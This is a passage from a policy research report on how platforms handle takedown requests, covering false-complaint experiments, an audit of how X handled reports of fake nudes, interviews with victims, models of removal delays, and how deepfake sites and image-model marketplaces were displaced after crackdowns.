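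5. Uploaders must have a complaints procedure in which a person reviews the decision, and access to an out-of-court body and the courts.

The first safeguard is the hardest to satisfy because a filter can detect twenty seconds of a song but usually can't detect whether the video is making fun of it. Germany responded by presuming that certain small uses are lawful. If an upload uses less than half of a work, combines it with other content and includes no more than 15 seconds of film or sound, it normally stays online while the service deals with a complaint. This protects many memes and short quotations, but a parody that uses the whole chorus doesn't qualify automatically, so the uploader has to mark it as lawful when the filter flags it.

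These safeguards suit a system in which owners know their works and can describe them in advance. They also rely on uploaders to complain when a filter makes a mistake, and YouTube's records give little reason to expect that most will.

### Germany's rejected complaints

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is the best-known test of the over-removal prediction outside copyright. From January 2018 it required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. The law covered offences such as incitement to hatred and criminal insults. Fines could reach €50 million, and critics expected networks to delete almost anything reported to them.

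Platforms rejected most of the complaints they received under Germany's NetzDG in the first half of 2018. YouTube removed about 27% of some 215,000 reported items, Twitter removed about 11% of some 265,000, and Facebook removed about 21% of only 1,704. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced the NetzDG, but these figures are still a serious problem for the simplest version of the over-removal theory, in which a platform under threat of a fine grants every request.

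One explanation is that the threat was weaker than it looked, because the government could fine a network for systematic failures in its procedures but not for an occasional wrong decision. The companies were also large enough to employ trained reviewers, and many complaints were about posts that were merely offensive. A small website facing statutory damages for copyright infringement is in a different position.

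The rejection rates also don't show whether the removals were right. Suppose that 10% of the items reported to YouTube were unlawful. Since YouTube removed 27%, it wrongly removed at least 17% of the reported items, which is more than six in ten removals. If 40% were unlawful, it left up at least 13% of the reported items that it should have removed. To find out which is closer to the truth, an independent reviewer would have to examine a sample of the posts, as Urban's team did with copyright notices.

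Facebook's low total shows another weakness of self-reported figures. Its NetzDG complaint form was hard to find, and Facebook did not fully count the many reports that users made through its ordinary reporting system. In 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for incomplete reporting. The networks also usually checked a reported post against their own rules before considering German law. If a company tightened those rules because of the NetzDG, the resulting removals would look voluntary.

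The EU's database of moderation decisions has the same problem on a larger scale. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must send the database a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million statements that eight large social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days. Platforms almost always cite their own terms of service instead of a law.

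Researchers have used the database to estimate removal delays, but they can't use it to determine how often platforms remove too much. It doesn't contain the posts themselves. It also omits rejected complaints, because platforms only have to explain restrictions, so it has no equivalent of the NetzDG rejection rates. Platforms publish separate totals for appeals and reversed decisions, but these totals have the same limits as YouTube's dispute figures.

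### Why fake nudes are different

Content ID works because a record label can supply a song before anyone copies it. Even then, an error in the reference file affects every match, and YouTube warned in its first copyright report that flawed files can restrict lawful expression. A victim of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) has no reference file to supply until someone has made the picture and she has found it. She could provide a photo of her face, but software searching for it would also find ordinary pictures of her, such as graduation photos.

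Copyright also has an industry of professional complainants. In 2025, 4,454 companies and other owners using Content ID accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Most victims of fake nudes file their own complaints, about pictures they happened to find. The billions of copyright notices show how much a platform can process when senders have money and search software, but they are almost no help in understanding the fake nudes that nobody reports.

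The error rates don't transfer easily either. A teenager who reports a link to a fake nude of herself is unlikely to make a keyword mistake and doesn't need to understand fair use. The greater risk is that someone lies, for example by posing as an adult performer to get her lawful pictures removed. The case of the woman who sent so many requests to Google Image Search also suggests that people who feel harassed will use whatever procedure gets results, so some may use a removal process for intimate images against posts that contain none.

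Filtering for known fake nudes probably also blocks less lawful speech by mistake than filtering for copyrighted works. The same film clip can be piracy on one channel and criticism on another, but a realistic fake nude of a private person who never agreed to it rarely has a lawful version. A filter could still wrongly block pictures whose subject consented, some political satire, and real news photographs. A platform could therefore use looser matching for known fake nudes than for songs, provided that a person checks doubtful matches.

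In the United States, it will be hard to tell whether platforms make few mistakes with these pictures, because the Take It Down Act does not require them to publish how many requests they receive or reject. Without counter-notices, there may be no dispute rate either.

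## Experiments and simulations on how notices are handled

Company records show how many items platforms remove, but rarely whether the removals were right. To test this, some researchers post a plainly lawful page and complain about it under a false name, so that any removal is a mistake.

### False complaints about lawful pages

In 2003, three Oxford researchers, Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung, tested two internet providers, one in Britain and one in the United States. According to Copyright Evidence Wiki's *Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (N.D.)*, they wanted to see how closely providers examine a notice before acting on it. They put part of the free speech chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on a homepage at each provider and stated that the text was in the public domain. They then complained from a Hotmail address on behalf of the John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation,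 which they had invented.

Of the two providers, only the British one complied, removing the page within 24 hours. The American one asked for the good-faith statement that US copyright law requires, and the researchers stopped there because they would have had to lie under penalty of perjury. They concluded that American law makes it harder to bring a site down. Two companies are too few to establish that, and Nas (2004) points out in *The Multatuli Project* that nothing suggested the American provider had looked at the page either. The required statement also might not stop a real abuser who is willing to lie.

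Ahlert (2004), in *How Liberty was lost on the internet*, complained that notice-and-takedown rules move the whole burden onto unaccountable companies. He argued that nobody would do this with drink driving, which is also hard to police. But many American states do hold bars liable for serving drunk customers who go on to crash, which weakens the comparison.

Nas, who worked for the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, ran a larger version in 2004 with ten Dutch providers. The text was an 1871 fable about democracy by the novelist Multatuli, with a note at the bottom that it was in the public domain. The complaints came from the "legal advisor" of an invented society, again with a Hotmail address. Seven of the ten providers removed the page. One host took three hours and told its customer that the infringement was a fact. Another, without being asked, sent the complainant the customer's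 address, phone number and year of birth. Two companies required a formal questionnaire. Nas returned it with a fake address and the phone number of Rotterdam's city hall, and both companies told the customer to take the page down.

Of the three providers that left the text up, UPC distrusted the Hotmail address and Freeler never dealt with the complaint. Only XS4ALL showed any sign of having read the page, and its lawyer replied that the author had died long ago. This means only one provider in ten checked whether the complaint was true, a worse result than the 70% removal rate suggests. The providers told the customer about the complaint before they removed the page, but Nas had decided in advance that the customer would never reply. A real customer could have pointed to the date on the text, although the records of counter-notices suggest that most would not have replied.

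Rishabh Dara ran a similar test in India in 2011, soon after new rules gave intermediaries (companies that host or carry other people's content) 36 hours to act on a complaint. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, he sent frivolous notices to seven intermediaries, varying them to test different parts of the rules. Six of the seven restricted more content than the law required, and hundreds of pages disappeared, according to Index on Censorship. Dara held a fellowship that the Centre ran in partnership with Google India. Google had an interest in lighter liability, so an independent replication would be valuable, but the funding does not explain why six companies gave in to frivolous complaints.

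These tests measure how often a bad complaint succeeds. To estimate how much lawful content disappears, we also need to know how many complaints are bad. In Urban and colleagues' sample of requests to Google, 4.2% named the wrong work. If 70% of such requests succeeded, as in the Dutch test, about 3% of all requests would lead to a wrongful removal of this kind. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different companies and decades. The success rate also depends on who reads the complaints. The large networks that rejected most complaints under Germany's NetzDG had trained reviewers, while the seven Dutch providers that removed the page, including large companies such as Tiscali and Wanadoo, showed no grasp of basic copyright law.

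### A remedy tested in the laboratory

Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec (2022) studied how notices are handled through a laboratory game in *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement*. Some players acted as providers who received complaints, and others as creators whose content the providers could remove. Providers took down too much lawful content, as economists had predicted from the incentives, and creators objected too rarely.

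Fiala and Husovec then let creators take disputes to an outside body, whose fees made the provider pay for a wrongful removal. Providers removed less lawful content and made more accurate decisions, largely because creators began to use the procedure.

The fee gives a provider a reason to treat everyone's posts more carefully, even if most creators still never appeal. Suppose a provider wrongly removes 100 posts, and ten creators appeal and win. If each appeal costs the provider €50, its mistakes cost €500. A quick look at all 100 complaints, at €3 each, would have cost €300.

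The result may not carry over fully to real platforms. In a game, the experimenter can define which content is lawful, but a real dispute body has to decide, for example, whether a video is satire. The players also had no reason to fear that an objection would reveal their home address to an abusive former partner. Still, the EU has adopted a similar rule in the Digital Services Act, which makes the platform pay the outside body's fees when the uploader wins.

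### One nude picture, two complaint forms

A platform can also make the opposite mistake and leave up something it should remove. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* and found that whether X removed the content depended entirely on which reporting form they used.

The researchers used an image generator to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, then checked with facial-recognition and reverse-image searches that the faces matched nobody. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They reported the posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the posts from the other five as non-consensual nudity. In both kinds of report, they stated that the person reporting did not consent to the post and asked X to remove it immediately. They then watched the posts for three weeks.

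| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, mean 20.3 | No removals |
| Accounts that X suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X's stated policy at the time was to immediately and permanently suspend the original poster of such a picture, but the accounts reported for non-consensual nudity did not even receive a notification.

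X handled the copyright reports in batches and removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only five decisions. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation. If X had removed five of ten batches at random, the probability of its choosing exactly the five copyright batches would have been 1 in 252.

Differences between the forms are a more serious concern. The copyright reports contained several extra legal statements because X had asked for more information when the team tried a short version. The nudity form required an official ID, which a fictional woman does not have, so X may have set those reports aside for lack of proof. The posts averaged eight views each, so other users had little chance to report them. X might have reacted differently to a fake nude of a celebrity or one with a million views. The team tested only one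 platform and used only pictures of young white women.

Li told the University of Michigan that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). This is the most natural reading of the audit, because X could lose its safe harbour by ignoring a copyright notice, while no federal law then penalised it for ignoring a report of non-consensual nudity. However, the audit compared two whole procedures and did not vary the penalty alone. X was already receiving more than 150,000 copyright notices a year, so it had the staff and software to process 25 more. The audit doesn't show how large a penalty has to be, or how quickly a company builds an equally fast process once a new law requires one.

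The copyright half of the audit was, in effect, another test with false complaints. Each notice claimed copyright on behalf of a woman who does not exist, in a machine-made picture that American law probably does not protect. X accepted all 25, though it had little chance of spotting the deception because the notices were complete and linked to a supposed original. X seems to have checked the paperwork, as the American provider did in 2003, but this time the researchers had completed it. The experiment supports both the case for legal duties and the worry about over-removal. Li warned that a law requiring fast removals "risks creating collateral damage".

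Most victims of deepfakes can't use the fast route, a copyright notice, because they hold no copyright in a picture that someone else generated. The route also has drawbacks for those who can use it. X emailed the full notice, including the sender's name and address, to the reported accounts, and each notice removed only one post. In a preliminary test with duplicates, X left the second copy up even if the same account had posted it.

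Copyright notices sent to Google show a similar gap between delisting and removal. When people without a commercial interest used these notices against intimate images, Google removed more than half of the links from its search results within 48 hours, but the median picture stayed on the original website for more than 45 days. A victim who searches for her name may see a quick improvement while the picture remains available to anyone who has the address.

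Repeating the X audit under the Take It Down Act would be the best way to find out whether the new duty has closed the gap between the two forms. So far, researchers have looked mostly at the forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three checks of the reporting procedures on 16 apps and platforms in the week before the May 2026 deadline. A month later, the Applied Social Media Lab (2026) compared the interfaces and policies of seven large platforms and judged the systems opaque, inconsistent and burdensome. A good form is necessary but does not ensure removal, since X had a working nudity form in 2024 and removed nothing.

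### What happens to real victims

Some of the same researchers interviewed 13 American adults who had tried to get intimate images of themselves removed, because tests with fictional victims can't show how filing a report burdens real ones. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, found that many of the delays began before the platform had received a usable complaint.

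Reporting tools often conflicted with the steps people took to protect themselves. One participant had repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to share her nude photos, and Reddit then prevented her from reporting him. On Discord, she had deleted messages she could not bear to see, which also deleted the evidence. Someone whose stolen photos appeared on an impersonator's account had to choose impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content as the reason for reporting it, although all three applied. This person asked 10 to 15 friends to report the account too and filed a new report every day until it came down.

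The most common complaint was getting no response. After one woman's photo had been on Tumblr for two weeks, so many people had downloaded and shared it that she saw no way to undo the spread, and she spent years trying to get it removed. She was also angry that platforms leave a picture up while they review it. If every viewer can make a new copy during the review, even a correct decision comes too late.

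Another participant filled in Google's form four to six times, roughly every two or three days, because the websites uploaded the photos again as soon as they noticed a removal. Some photos disappeared for only 24 hours. If a photo is up for 48 hours before each removal and returns 24 hours later, it is visible two thirds of the time. Cutting the removal time to two hours would reduce that to about 8%, provided the victim notices and reports each new copy immediately. A very short deadline therefore helps much more here than with a single upload that nobody discovers for months, but the victim has to keep reporting new copies, which blocking re-uploads would make unnecessary.

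Ten participants had been able to stop reporting and said how long it took. Three of them needed 12 hours or less, and the other seven needed between several months and three years. Two more participants were still reporting when interviewed. These times run until the participant could stop reporting, which is not always when the last picture disappeared, because some people avoid looking for new copies.

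We can't tell from thirteen interviews how common these experiences are. Li and colleagues recruited partly through an organisation that supports victims, which probably brought in unusually difficult cases. They also interviewed only people who had at least started a report, so the study leaves out anyone who gave up before that. The cases they describe in most detail involve real photos that someone stole or shared. But deepfake victims face the same forms, and often have less evidence because they never had the original file.

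Two details fit the X audit well. Few participants had a lawyer, but platforms responded much more readily to those who did. And the woman whose photo spread from Tumblr got it removed from the site only after Congress increased platforms' liability for sex trafficking in 2018. Tumblr responded by banning all nudity, which removed her photo along with lawful pictures that people had chosen to share.

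### How many views a removal can still prevent

The value of a removal depends on how quickly people would have lost interest anyway. Suppose that the number of new views per hour falls by half every h hours. Half of all the views then come in the first h hours, a quarter in the next h hours, and so on. If the platform removes the post T hours after it appears, T/h half-lives have passed, and the share of views still to come is

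2^(−T/h).

The same result follows from the hourly rate, v(t) = v₀ · 2^(−t/h). Views from time T onwards total (v₀ · h / ln 2) · 2^(−T/h), and views from the start total v₀ · h / ln 2. Dividing the first total by the second gives 2^(−T/h).

If D hours pass before anyone complains and removal follows 48 hours later, the share becomes 2^(−(D+48)/h), or 2^(−D/h) × 2^(−48/h). A given delay before the complaint therefore shrinks the benefit of a fast response by the same proportion, however fast the response is.

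| Half-life of attention | Reported at once, removed after 48 hours | Reported after 3 days, removed 48 hours later | Reported after 3 days, removed 2 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.4% | Almost 0% | 0.02% |
| 1 day | 25% | 3% | 12% |
| 1 week | 82% | 61% | 74% |

A 48-hour limit can prevent almost none of the views of a post that people forget within a day, but it can prevent most views of a picture that keeps turning up in searches for the victim's name, even if she finds it late. If the rate of viewing halves each day and she reports the picture at once, cutting the platform's time from 48 hours to two would raise the share of views prevented from 25% to 94%. If she first sees the picture after ten days, even instant removal would prevent only 0.1% of the views.

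The half-life varies widely between platforms and posts. Li and colleagues cite research in which online content peaked within 30 hours and popular hashtags lost attention after 17 hours. Those figures come from material that people were eager to share, but a picture on a pornography site can draw a small number of viewers for years. Attention can also return, such as when someone sends an old link to the victim's new employer. That one view may do more damage than a thousand views by strangers, but the formula gives it no extra weight.

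### Delays on five platforms

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* reports actual takedown delays from the EU's database of moderation decisions. Truong and colleagues took the posts that five platforms had removed or restricted as illegal in 2024 and calculated how long each had been online. They then fitted a curve that assumes a post has the same chance of removal every day. The average delays were about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

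The YouTube figure is weak evidence about deepfakes, because about 92% of its cases were copyright violations. TikTok is the only one of the five platforms with a usable figure for non-consensual intimate images, and its average for those 12,271 cases was also six days.

These averages are probably too low. The fitted curve gives little weight to the posts that stayed up longest, and the database leaves out illegal posts that nobody removed. The sample is also narrow, since platforms describe more than 99% of their decisions as enforcement of their own terms. The researchers left out X because of suspicious patterns in its data.

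To estimate how such delays affect viewers, the team simulated a social network of 10,006 accounts with a structure taken from real Twitter data. At each step, a simulated user can write a post, reshare one from their feed or do nothing. The users prefer posts that are appealing, recent and popular. About one post in a hundred is illegal, and the platform removes each illegal post with a fixed probability at every step. The researchers varied this probability between settings to produce average delays from two hours to two years. They ran each setting 70 times and compared it with 70 runs without removals.

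Removing illegal content within about nine hours on average cut the amount of it, the number of times users saw it and the number of users who saw it by 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, views and viewers fell by only about 60%. Removal made almost no difference when the delay exceeded 46 days, as it did on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube.

The one-day result may seem better than the half-life formula would predict, partly because an average of one day includes many posts that come down within an hour or two. If removal times vary at random as the simulation assumes, with an average of τ hours, the share of views prevented is h/(h + 0.69τ), where h is the half-life in hours. For a half-life of six hours and an average delay of 48, that is 15%, compared with 0.4% if every post comes down at exactly 48 hours. A platform that removes the obvious cases immediately can therefore protect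 people far better than one that always takes the full 48 hours, although both could comply with the Take It Down Act.

The new formula matches the simulation's 60% if the half-life is about 25 hours. It then gives 20% for TikTok's six-day average and 3% for a 46-day delay. For very fast removal, it gives a smaller benefit than the simulation does, plausibly because early removal also stops people from resharing the post.

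Several of the simulation's assumptions favour takedowns. When the platform removes a post, the post disappears from every feed and nobody uploads it again, which is closer to a perfect staydown system than to anything the interview participants described. Illegal posts are also assumed to be no more appealing than others. If people are especially keen to share a fake nude of a celebrity, slow removal is even less useful than the results suggest. However, the simulation may also understate the benefit of takedowns because its users never learn from removals, whereas some real users might post less if they expected quick removals.

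The platforms' own reports for 2024 give a median response time of less than a day after a notification. Even if those figures make the companies look faster than they are, much of a delay of weeks or months must come before anyone has found or reported the post. This may be the most important result for lawmakers, because a deadline for responding to notifications can't shorten that part of the delay, but better search tools for victims and automatic detection could.

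### When one share leads to another

Philipp Schneider and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu (2023) estimated in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* that removal within 24 hours could reduce the harm from the most harmful content, even on a platform as fast as Twitter, where content has a half-life of minutes. They used a self-exciting model, in which each share can trigger further shares.

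A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that interest in each individual share has a half-life of h, and that each share leads to n further shares on average, where n is less than 1. New shares partly replace the interest that fades, so activity as a whole falls more slowly, with a half-life of h/(1 − n). The part of the spread still to come after T hours is

2^(−(1−n)T/h).

A common industry estimate for the half-life of a Twitter post is 24 minutes. With that half-life, if each share leads to n = 0.5 further shares on average, a takedown after 24 hours can prevent virtually none of the harm. With n = 0.9, it can still prevent 1.6%. With n = 0.98, it can prevent 44%, because new people keep passing the post on. A platform with too few reviewers should therefore look first at the posts that are still spreading.

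Schneider and Rizoiu assumed that removal happens within a fixed 24 hours, but the EU's Digital Services Act sets no such limit. The simplified formula also assumes that removing the original stops all later shares, which is true of reposts within a platform but not of downloaded copies. And the most viral content is not typical of synthetic NCII. When a student posts a fake nude in a class group chat, almost everyone who matters to the victim may see it within an hour without any further sharing.

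### What to do while the platform checks

Nas, who tested wrongful removals, and victims interviewed in other research disagree about whether a disputed item should stay up while the platform decides. Nas wanted providers to leave the material up and give customers at least three working days to respond, whereas victims want the picture taken down before the review. If views have a half-life of one day, 87.5% of them occur during a three-day wait. Leaving a fake nude up that long allows most of the harm that removal could have prevented, but leaving up a lawful text, such as an essay by Multatuli, lets most of its readers see it before anyone can remove it by mistake.

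A single deadline can't suit both intimate images and election videos. France tried a 24-hour limit in its 2020 law against online hate, but the Constitutional Council struck it down, partly because platforms had no time to wait for a judge to decide whether a post was unlawful. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms remove obvious cases at once and temporarily show doubtful posts to fewer people while they check. For intimate images, it makes sense to go further and hide the picture as soon as the person shown reports it, then restore it if a reviewer finds that the report was false. A mistaken report would then hide the picture for a few hours or days, which matters much less than the same delay for a video about tomorrow's election.

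## What happened to sites and model marketplaces after crackdowns

In February 2018 Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum for fake celebrity pornography with about 90,000 subscribers. A site called MrDeepfakes opened about a week later and became the best-known place to watch such videos, order custom ones and learn how to make them. It had more than 650,000 users when it closed on 5 May 2025. Its operators said an unnamed "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently.

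Closing a site removes everything on it at once but also gives every user a reason to look for another site the same day. The benefit therefore depends on displacement, the d in the earlier model.

### Three forums after MrDeepfakes closed

On 28 April 2025, a week before the site closed, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had already indicated he would sign. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) treated the vote and the closure as a single shock and looked for its effects on three other sites. On 4chan, they studied the board where users request sexual images. They call the other two sites Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum with a section for fakes of well-known people, and Website B is an image-sharing site where users tag their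 own uploads.

A plain before-and-after comparison could mislead, because activity on adult sites rises and falls for many reasons. The researchers instead used a synthetic control, which is an estimate of how many posts the deepfake section would have received without the shock. It works like this:

1. Count the weekly posts in the deepfake section and in the other pornographic categories on the same site.
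2. Find the weighted average of the other categories that best tracks the deepfake section before the shock. If category j has Y_jt posts in week t and weight w_j, choose weights that are never negative and add up to one, so that Σ w_j Y_jt is as close as possible to the deepfake section's count.
3. Keep those weights and calculate the same average for each of the 23 weeks after the shock.
4. Subtract that forecast from the real count. The difference is the estimated effect.

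Suppose the number of posts in the deepfake section before the shock tracked 60% of the number in one category plus 40% of the number in another. If those categories have 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a week in June, the forecast for the deepfake section is 1,400. If 2,100 posts appear there, the gap is 700.

To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other categories, as if the shock had hit that one instead. They then ranked all 27 categories by how much worse the forecast became after April. If the shock had no effect, a deepfake section would rank first by chance about 4% of the time.

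| Section | Average weekly gap in posts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, request board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The gap on Website A is about half of what its fakes section received in an average week of the study. It is about a third of the weekly average on the 4chan board and about an eighth in Website B's AI category. Website A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than forecast. The results for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" on Website B are not statistically significant.

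The 4chan figure counts every post on the board, including replies. The researchers also read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and found that 86% were requests for synthetic NCII. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

### Did the crackdown cause the rise?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock mainly moved activity between sites instead of reducing it. Their data are good evidence against a large, lasting fall in activity on these three sites, but much weaker evidence that the vote or the closure caused the rise.

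The two events came a week apart, so the method can't separate their effects. On Website A, posts also began to exceed the forecast in mid-March, while MrDeepfakes was still open. The researchers moved the start date to 16 March, the deadline for sites to assess their illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts, and the break with the earlier trend looked much sharper. They suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. That is possible, but it would be strange for users to respond to a coming criminal law by posting more of what it prohibits.

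An outage took all of 4chan down from 14 to 25 April, ending three days before the House vote. The comparison boards went down too, which should cancel out most of the disruption, but only if their users came back at the same pace. The study had only nine usable comparison boards, so even a first-place rank would occur by chance one time in ten, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

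A more basic problem is that the method assumes nothing else affected deepfakes differently from other pornography in those months. Better image and video generators would violate that assumption, because they add posts to an AI category but not to one for vintage photographs. The results on Website B fit this explanation rather well. MrDeepfakes accepted only celebrity targets, so its former users should have added to the "Celebrities" and "Fakes" categories, which did not grow significantly. Users may simply have changed their tags, as the researchers acknowledge.

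The Act may have affected the comparison categories too. It also covers real intimate images, and those categories include voyeur pictures and material from paid OnlyFans accounts. If the Act discouraged people from posting these, the forecast was too low and the gap looks bigger than it was.

The rise also seems too large to be explained by displacement from MrDeepfakes alone. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts there by 1,880 contributors over several years, or fewer than 200 posts a week. Website A's weekly gap is several times that. Some former viewers may have started posting elsewhere, but growth in demand or better tools probably explains more of the increase.

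The study's most important limit for the comparison with upstream controls is that its data end in September 2025, more than seven months before platforms had to remove reported pictures within 48 hours. It therefore tests the effects of a legal signal and the closure of one site, but not of takedown.

The three sites also differ in how they handle removal requests. Website A has no removal procedure and appears to ignore even copyright notices. Its domain and hosting records point to Belize. Website B generally seems to comply with requests, and it lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material users may not post. 4chan explains how to send a Take It Down request, but its threads disappear within days, so by the time anyone handles a request, the picture may be gone from the board and saved on other people's computers.

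Users knew about the new law, but it didn't seem to worry them much. In the 4chan threads from late 2025 that Medeiros and colleagues studied, one user asked whether the police had arrested anyone under it, and another answered that they had not. This was before the first prison sentence under the Act. Some long-standing users moved to private groups on an encrypted messaging app because they believed the law did not cover them there. Studies of public forums don't cover posts in such groups, so they probably miss some of the displacement.

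Earlier crackdowns had mixed results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare the crackdown they studied with the 2018 American law that increased platforms' liability for sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks of its passage, but within months advertisements and visits had increased on offshore sites. They also cite studies in which bans reduced activity and abuse on the platform that imposed them. These findings are compatible because a ban can reduce abuse on one platform without reducing it elsewhere.

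### Downloadable models of real people

Closing a site also leaves its users with the tools they used to make the pictures. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for such tools on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, and Hugging Face, a general library of AI models. By December 2024, Civitai users had uploaded 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Four in five of these models were LoRAs. The researchers also labelled 2,083 models of identifiable people from the two sites by hand and found that 96% depicted women.

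Not all of these women were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Training a model of someone took as few as 20 photos and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

These figures measure what people could make with the models, not what they made. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run the models. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude", but uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people. Its rules did not clearly prohibit a model that could produce such images, as long as the sample pictures on the model's page were not sexual. Download counts are also a poor guide to how many pictures people made, because one person may try a model once and delete it while another makes thousands.

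Civitai users could also offer rewards, called bounties, for custom work. Most bounties were for LoRAs, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). Unlike a single picture, a LoRA is a tool that other people can reuse to make more pictures. The best reason to act against models is that deleting one can prevent many pictures that nobody would have reported.

### Civitai's ban and the companies behind it

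Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of fetish material on 23 April 2025, stopped creators from earning money from content depicting real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

A month later Civitai banned models and images of real people altogether. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), describes the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. At about the same time, the company paused card payments and turned to cryptocurrency. The ban required neither notices from victims nor changes to base models by their developers.

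Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai's ban covered every depiction of a real person, even one suitable for children, so a fan's model for drawing portraits of a singer had to be removed along with a model for making nude pictures of her. If most of the deleted models had mainly innocent uses, the ban was a serious case of overreach, but nobody has measured how people used them.

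### Where the deleted models went

Civitai users organised to save models the site was deleting and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The uploads broke Hugging Face's rules on consent, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

About one in ten of the deleted models therefore reappeared on that site. Those models could account for a much larger share of use, because people are likely to save popular models first. In data Hawkins and colleagues collected before the ban, the 100 most popular celebrity models were 0.3% of the total but accounted for nearly 10% of the downloads. This makes the ban's effect on the number of pictures much harder to estimate than its effect on the number of models.

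*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) is the broadest later measurement. It covered eight model-sharing sites up to May 2026 and found 23,947 models, counting versions and copies separately, whose descriptions advertised something that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. About 12% were still available through an archive site after the original host had banned them. Only 935 of the models were for making pictures of real people, and most of the others were for general sexual content or copyrighted characters, so the 12% is not a survival rate for models of real people.

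On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first tightening, a large batch of its models appeared on the archive. Wang and colleagues describe this as a sudden migration, but it looks more like a backup than developers leaving. The archive copies listings from other sites, so a single bulk import would look the same in the data. Uploads of new models of this kind to Civitai also barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

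The archive was also important to the people making synthetic NCII on 4chan in early 2026. Cui and colleagues found that 98.7% of the sexual models shared on the request board came through a single archive, and that the original hosts had deleted 63% of the models shared there at least once. They collected only links that still worked, so their sample excluded any model that had disappeared completely. The 63% therefore shows that deletion often fails, but it can't be used to estimate the success rate.

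Takedowns can disrupt these archives too. The archive that Wang and colleagues studied holds mostly links and relies mainly on Hugging Face to store backup copies. They traced 3,820 of its files to just 424 Hugging Face accounts. Hugging Face is large enough to review that many accounts, and removing the files would break many of the archive's links at once. Users who had kept copies would probably upload some of the files again.

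Deletion also seems to have made some models harder to get. In July 2025 a 4chan user complained that, since Civitai's ban, people had to make new LoRAs privately, and that none could be found for two celebrities. Medeiros and colleagues recorded a brief rise in mentions of such tools on the board in July and August, which they treat as a possible sign of displacement from Civitai. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with the level before it.

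Such scarcity mostly protects celebrities. They have hundreds of public photos to train on and many fans who might want the resulting model, whereas few strangers would download a model of somebody's classmate. Current tools can undress or animate a person from a single photo, so a student targeting a classmate doesn't need a LoRA of her. Cui and colleagues found that SDXL, the base model for many of the shared LoRAs, accounted for 36% of the celebrity images they traced but 18% of the images of other people.

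### Companies that nudification services depend on

Nudification services pose a different problem from general model libraries because their operators want the harmful output. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, counted nearly 200 nudification programs. They point out that filtering prompt words is useless when the user's only input is a photo. Ding and colleagues collected evidence on several kinds of companies these services depend on.

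| Type of company | Evidence that services depend on it | Action so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and sign-in | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudification sites, and 53 offered Google sign-in | MrDeepfakes closed after one provider withdrew |
| Search engines | 99.7% of searches for a public figure's name plus "deepfake" returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page | 47 state attorneys general asked for blocking and warnings in 2025 |
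| App stores | Google's store had 55 apps that could undress women or put them in bikinis, and Apple's had 47 | Both companies removed dozens after press coverage |
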